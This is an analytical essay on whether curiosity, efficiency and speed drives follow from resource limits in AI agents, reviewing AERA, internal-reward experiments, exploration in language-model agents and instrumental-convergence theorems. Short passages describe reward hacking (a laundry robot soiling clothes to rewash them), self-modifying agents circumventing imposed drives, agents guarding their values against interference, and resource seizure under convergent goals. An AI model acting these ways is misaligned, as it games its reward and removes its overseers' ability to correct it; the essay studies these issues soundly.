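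Christopher Thornton, an information theorist, worries that an agent's expectations now explain most of its behaviour. He imagines a camera robot at a football stadium that treats areas of plain colour as improbable. It wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which fits its expectations better than anything on the pitch. Another robot, with human-like expectations, flees from a pink elephant. Both robots reduce their surprise, so the principle of reducing surprise alone could not have predicted which behaviour each would show. The philosopher Andy Clark agrees with Friston about the dark room, but doubts that the principle accounts for every important feature of the human mind.

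A designer cannot count on evolution to supply a robot's expectations. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, make this point about agents with no built-in preferences. They found that one such agent, which minimised surprise, almost never reached the exit of a simple maze. Even suitable expectations may get the robot out of the room without making it explore. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish the question of why an agent avoids an impoverished environment from the question of why it actively explores new ones.

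Steunebrink and colleagues avoid the dark room problem by adopting Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, which an agent cannot keep earning in a dark room. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that an agent rewarded for the degree of compression, rather than for improving it, could choose to sit in uniform darkness.

This works, but the reward does not follow from scarcity. Limited storage gives the robot a reason to compress what it has observed, but no reason to observe more. Schmidhuber did not think storage was scarce. In 2008 he estimated that half of a human brain's 10^14 synapses, at six bits each, could hold 3 × 10^14 bits. Spread over a lifetime of 3 × 10^9 seconds, that is 100,000 bits per second, about enough for a film of reasonable quality. He expected affordable machines to exceed this capacity soon. If he was right, the 2013 paper's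 claim that a machine cannot store everything is doubtful, but his own argument for curiosity is unaffected.

A reward for progress also needs to count losses, or a robot can earn more by undoing its work and repeating it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a laundry robot whose internal reward comes from cleaning dirty clothes. It may soil clean clothes so that it can wash them again, which is another kind of dark room. A curious robot might similarly forget a discovery in order to make it again. Suppose it learns to shorten a record from 1,000 bits to 400, forgets how, and then relearns it. If the reward counts losses as well as gains, the robot receives 600 − 600 + 600 = 600, the same as if it had remembered. If the reward counts only gains, the robot receives 1,200 and can earn another 600 each time it forgets and relearns.

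The best argument from scarcity to curiosity, which Steunebrink and colleagues also make, is that what a machine learns now may save it energy and time later. This gives the machine an instrumental reason to explore, but only if it has enough time left to benefit from what it learns.

### When there is too little time to explore

Suppose a machine has n trials at a task, and in each it can use a known method that always yields a reward of 0.5 or try an unknown one. There is a 0.3 probability that the unknown method always yields 1, and otherwise it always yields 0. One trial is enough to find out which.

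If it tries the unknown method first and it works, the machine keeps using it and earns n. If it fails, the machine has wasted one trial and earns 0.5 on each of the others. The expected total is therefore

0.3n + 0.7 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.65n − 0.35

compared with 0.5n for always using the known method.

| Trials available | Known method only | Unknown method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
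| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

Exploring is worthwhile only if the machine has at least three trials. If the unknown method had a 0.1 probability of working, the machine would need at least ten. Scarce time can therefore be a reason against curiosity. A built-in curiosity reward may also lead the machine to explore when it shouldn't. With two trials left, exploring loses only 0.05 on average, so an extra reward of 0.1 for trying something new would change the machine's choice.

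Steunebrink and colleagues can reply that their machine would try the unknown method during Play, when it has no assigned task to neglect. A failed trial then loses no task reward, and the expected total for n later tasks is 0.3n + 0.7 × 0.5n = 0.65n. This is better than 0.5n even if the machine performs the task only once, provided that the gain of 0.15 per task outweighs the energy and supervisor's time used.

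The reply depends on the machine having time to play. Suppose it has 1,000 of these tasks in a row and no break. It already knows how to do them, so under the 2013 scheme it keeps working and earns 500. Trying the unknown method once would raise the expected total to 649.65. A better rule would let the machine explore during Work when a failed trial would do no serious harm and enough similar tasks lie ahead for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss.

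## What later systems and experiments show

AERA could not have followed such a rule in 2013 because, as Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledged, it lacked a heuristic for exploration. They also acknowledged that curiosity had not been among its design principles. AERA is therefore a useful test of the claim in the paper's title, because it had limited computing power, memory, time and input, but its designers did not consider it curious.

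### AERA without curiosity

In their December 2013 report, Nivel and colleagues tested a version of AERA called S1, which had to learn to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. The two people saw each other on screens as animated figures with a desk of objects between them. S1 received data on their movements, the words a speech recogniser picked out, and the pitch and pauses of their speech. Its programmers had given it a few commands, such as grabbing and pointing, some models of what these commands do, and a few goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you".

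In the first experiment, the interviewer told the other person to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. In the second, the two discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. They used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar.

| | Moving blocks | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Time S1 spent watching | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
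| Turns it observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 could then take over either role. Among other things, it had learned to point when it said "there" and to use "it" for an object already mentioned. Nivel and colleagues checked for errors by inspecting videos, which lasted tens of minutes per role in the second experiment. S1's partner in that experiment was one of the people it had watched, so the result is weaker evidence that it could interview a stranger.

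S1 learned only from failed predictions and unexpected successes. It gave priority to explaining the kinds of prediction whose success rate had fallen furthest below its earlier best. Priority was proportional to the size of the drop (0.2 if the rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7), and drops below a set threshold got none. This is a little like curiosity, because it directs effort to where the system's models need work. But S1 could only choose among events that had already happened, and never did something like grab a cube just to see what would follow.

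Nivel and colleagues had tried "motor babbling", in which a system makes movements to learn their effects. The designers had to write the goals for babbling by hand and insert them at chosen moments, so they did not allow it in S1.

So S1's limits did not make it curious, although the same report repeats the claim that curiosity results from scarce input. The report also contains a more careful version of the claim. Nivel and colleagues propose adding curiosity partly because a system that rewrites itself from experience will make useless changes if its input is too sparse or misleading. Their remedies for a shortage of computing power are to ignore less likely predictions, delete models the system has not used recently, or lower the priority of some of its drives, none of which involves exploration.

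A shortage of time did change S1's behavior. S1 had watched an interviewer interrupt as the time limit approached. When it later played the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would fail, so it interrupted. It saved time as a means to its goals, just as the delivery robot saves energy for later parcels.

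### Experience-based AI

Steunebrink's next project was about keeping a system safe while it modifies itself. Kumar (2016) describes the project in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that recommended a $196,650 grant for it. In the approach, which Steunebrink called experience-based AI, the system makes many small changes to itself, tests them against experience, and gradually adopts or drops them. In slides from January 2017, Steunebrink (2017) required each change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, cite AERA as the proof of concept.

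In this project, Steunebrink again cited limits on energy, time and input, but to make a different argument. He told Kumar that an agent will not have enough of these resources "to do the optimal thing", and that designers cannot foresee every environment it will enter. He therefore doubted that a mathematical proof could guarantee safe behaviour in advance, and proposed teaching the agent like a child and testing it under pressure.

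The drives still come from the designers. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber specify that the system cannot delete a drive they impose, though they admit that careful programming cannot stop it from getting around one, for instance by altering its own hardware. According to Kumar, Steunebrink also wanted agents to protect their values against interference, which Omohundro had predicted agents would do whether or not anyone wanted them to. Making this a requirement is risky because an agent that has learned the wrong value would protect that value too.

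Work on AERA continues at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, with funding from Cisco since 2019. The AERA home page describes agents that learn by interacting with the world but does not mention curiosity. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, mentions the 2013 AERA report in one sentence as a precursor of today's self-improving agents, which mostly rely on large language models.

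### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

The best controlled evidence for the 2013 paper's advice comes from an earlier paper it does not cite, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). In it, Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked whether designers should give an agent their own goal. They used one reward to measure what the designer wanted and gave the agent a separate, internal reward to maximise. For each limited agent, they ran simulations to find the internal reward that produced the best result by the designer's measure.

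In their foraging task, a simulated bird moves around a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Besides a reward for eating, the internal reward could include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently:

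bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last took 100 steps ago earns 0.99.

In one experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Sorg and colleagues averaged each result over 200 runs of 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per run |
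|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent, which keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

A bird that moved at random ate about 700 times as many worms as one that planned with the designer's reward. This is probably because the planning bird kept returning to where it had found its first worm, while the next worm was always in another corridor. The best internal reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989.

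In another experiment the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When it could plan zero steps, it moved randomly whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference. When it could plan eight or more, it could find a route to any worm, and the plain reward was already optimal. Between these limits the bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

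This supports Schmidhuber's case for prewired curiosity, with one qualification: a machine can be too limited to benefit from a curiosity reward.

The bonus differs from Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress in a way that matters in this task. The bird can never learn to predict which of the two corridors will hold the next worm. Once it had learned everything else, it would make no more compression progress, but it would still have to search. Sorg and colleagues point out that the best limited agent in such an environment never stops exploring. A bird rewarded only for eating and for compression progress might eventually get stuck, just as the bird with the plain reward does.

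In a third experiment, the agent mainly needed to avoid a place it could not predict, rather than to be curious. The shortest route between two worm sites led through a dark room of two squares, which the bird's sensor could not tell apart. With the plain reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. That reward combined a small bonus (weight 0.047) for actions the bird had rarely tried, so that it would learn its surroundings, with a penalty (weight 0.963) for places where its predictions kept going wrong. Schmidhuber's reward would give the bird nothing for staying in such a place, but would not penalise it for going there.

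Designers who do not know a machine's future tasks need a reward that works in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues tested this by using the dark-room reward in a world where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm. With it, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for the plain reward and 0.0806 for a reward they had tuned to the new world. But the two worlds are quite similar, since each has one place the bird cannot model and should walk around.

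Their last experiment concerns effectiveness, by which the 2013 paper means speed. A simulated arm with two joints had to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. The designer's reward was −1 for every step. The best internal reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it made the arm learn faster at every setting except the one with the crudest representation of the arm's position. This suggests that the best way to make a machine save time may be to reward it for something other than saving time.

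In all five experiments, the researchers chose what the internal reward could include and used a search to set the weights. The agents' limits determined which rewards worked well, but did not create those rewards.

### Exploration without a curiosity reward

Some agents explore without a built-in incentive. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) gave a small language model no reward for exploring. They trained it to estimate the value of each possible action in simple games and take the action with the highest estimate.

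In one game the agent chooses among three slot machines with unknown odds. After each episode the odds change with probability 1/n, so they stay the same for n episodes on average. In the other game, Frozen Lake, the agent has to find a goal on a grid without falling into a hole, and the grid changes in the same way. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than random choice, and 1 means it does as well as an agent that already knows the best option.

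| Average episodes before a change (n) | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With n = 30, the agent did better on the slot machines than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. With n = 1, what the agent learned in one episode was useless in the next, and it did about as well as choosing at random. This fits the earlier calculation about known and unknown methods.

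Rentschler and Roberts also varied how much of its past the agent could remember, measured in tokens, the small units in which a language model processes data. On the slot machines, its score was 0.704 with 1,024 tokens, 0.792 with 256 and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120. Here a tighter memory limit removed exploration, the opposite of what the 2013 paper's title suggests.

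Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to disappear also when the agent valued only the current episode. The score fell to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but did not fall appreciably on the slot machines. They suggest that the language model's estimates vary somewhat like random draws from a range of plausible rewards, so the agent tries different machines without planning to learn from them. They have not established this explanation theoretically.

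The researchers also helped the agent by training it on data from random actions and filling its memory with more random actions before each test. It therefore did not have to discover the value of exploration from its own narrow experience, so these experiments do not resolve Schmidhuber's concern about the resources that discovery would take.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares training with and without an exploration bonus in an agent that retrieves paragraphs to answer questions. One version earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A second version could earn a further 0.1 if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The version without the bonus expanded its capabilities more. However, a memory conflict on a shared computer cluster had stopped training with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. The bonus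 also had little room to increase exploration, because even before this training the model tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem.

### Costs that produce drives

Neither study shows that an agent will save time or energy when its reward doesn't depend on them. Frozen Lake already favored speed, since the reward for reaching the goal in t steps was 1/t. The retrieval agent received the same reward for a correct answer however long it took to find it.

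The same problem arises with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose one is right 90% of the time when it writes 500 words and 91% of the time when it writes 5,000. A reward for correct answers alone favours the longer version, though it uses ten times as many words to gain one percentage point. A limit of 2,000 words would rule that version out, but the model would have no reason to write fewer than 2,000 if its accuracy kept rising up to that point. A penalty of 0.00001 per word would favour the short version, which would earn 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895 on average, compared with 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86 for the long one.

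In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) hypothesises that an agent might become curious if it is penalised for using resources. He considers an agent that cannot stop interacting with its surroundings and is penalised for its actions, its memory use and frequent changes to its behaviour. Better predictions would save it wasted computation and unnecessary changes, so it might be forced to improve them even without a reward for learning. Csaky would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if higher penalties made the agent's behaviour collapse without improving its predictions. This is the closest recent claim to the 2013 paper's title, but it is still a proposal for experiments. Even if it is right, only the curiosity would emerge by itself, because minimising the penalties is already part of the agent's objective.

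Research on animals does not usually derive curiosity from limits either. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) review evidence that rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and that monkeys will give up rewards for information that earns them no reward. They explain such behaviour by a single basic objective, such as keeping the widest variety of future actions and situations available. Limited memory and planning affect how an animal pursues this objective, but the objective does not come from those limits.

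An agent that seeks variety would still look after its energy supply, because it can only stay still when its battery is empty. Moreno-Bote and colleagues therefore treat food and water as means of satisfying an intrinsic motivation, whereas Omohundro treats exploration as a means to some other goal.

### Theorems about instrumental convergence

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of part of Omohundro's argument. In their model, the universe consists of regions, and the agent chooses an action in every region at each step. Some actions require or produce resources. The agent picks the plan whose final state has the highest utility.

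Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region but can extract resources there without any lasting loss. If those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere, every optimal plan includes extracting resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region only a little. Say the best result elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 13 with them. If the state of the region can make a difference of at most 2, the agent still takes the resources, because 13 is more than 10 + 2. If it can make a difference of 4, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

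Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in one region, which starts with four 0s, and does not care about a second region, which also has four bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to destroy two of the 0s in the first to change the other two into 1s. If it destroys all four bits in the second region, it has enough energy to change all four 0s in the first.

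The theorems therefore cover the acquisition of resources, but none of the 2013 paper's three drives:

- Efficiency: the agent has a reason to save energy only if the energy would improve the final state. In the example, a fifth unit would be worth nothing to it.
- Effectiveness: only the final state counts, so a plan that takes 1,000 steps is as good as one that reaches the same state in ten.
- Curiosity: the agent can already work out the best plan, so it has nothing to gain from exploring.

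Other writers had objected that intelligent machines would find it more useful to trade and cooperate with people. In this model, the agent trades only while trading brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means. The model represents self-preservation and self-improvement only crudely, because the agent is not part of the universe it acts on.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot be used to determine when a limited agent would start to behave like this. They suggest that extending it to such agents might reveal instrumental goals that an unlimited agent would not have, such as acquiring computing power, learning logical truths that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational. An agent that sought out such truths because they were useful to it would have an instrumental form of curiosity, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not prove that limited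 agents would seek them out.
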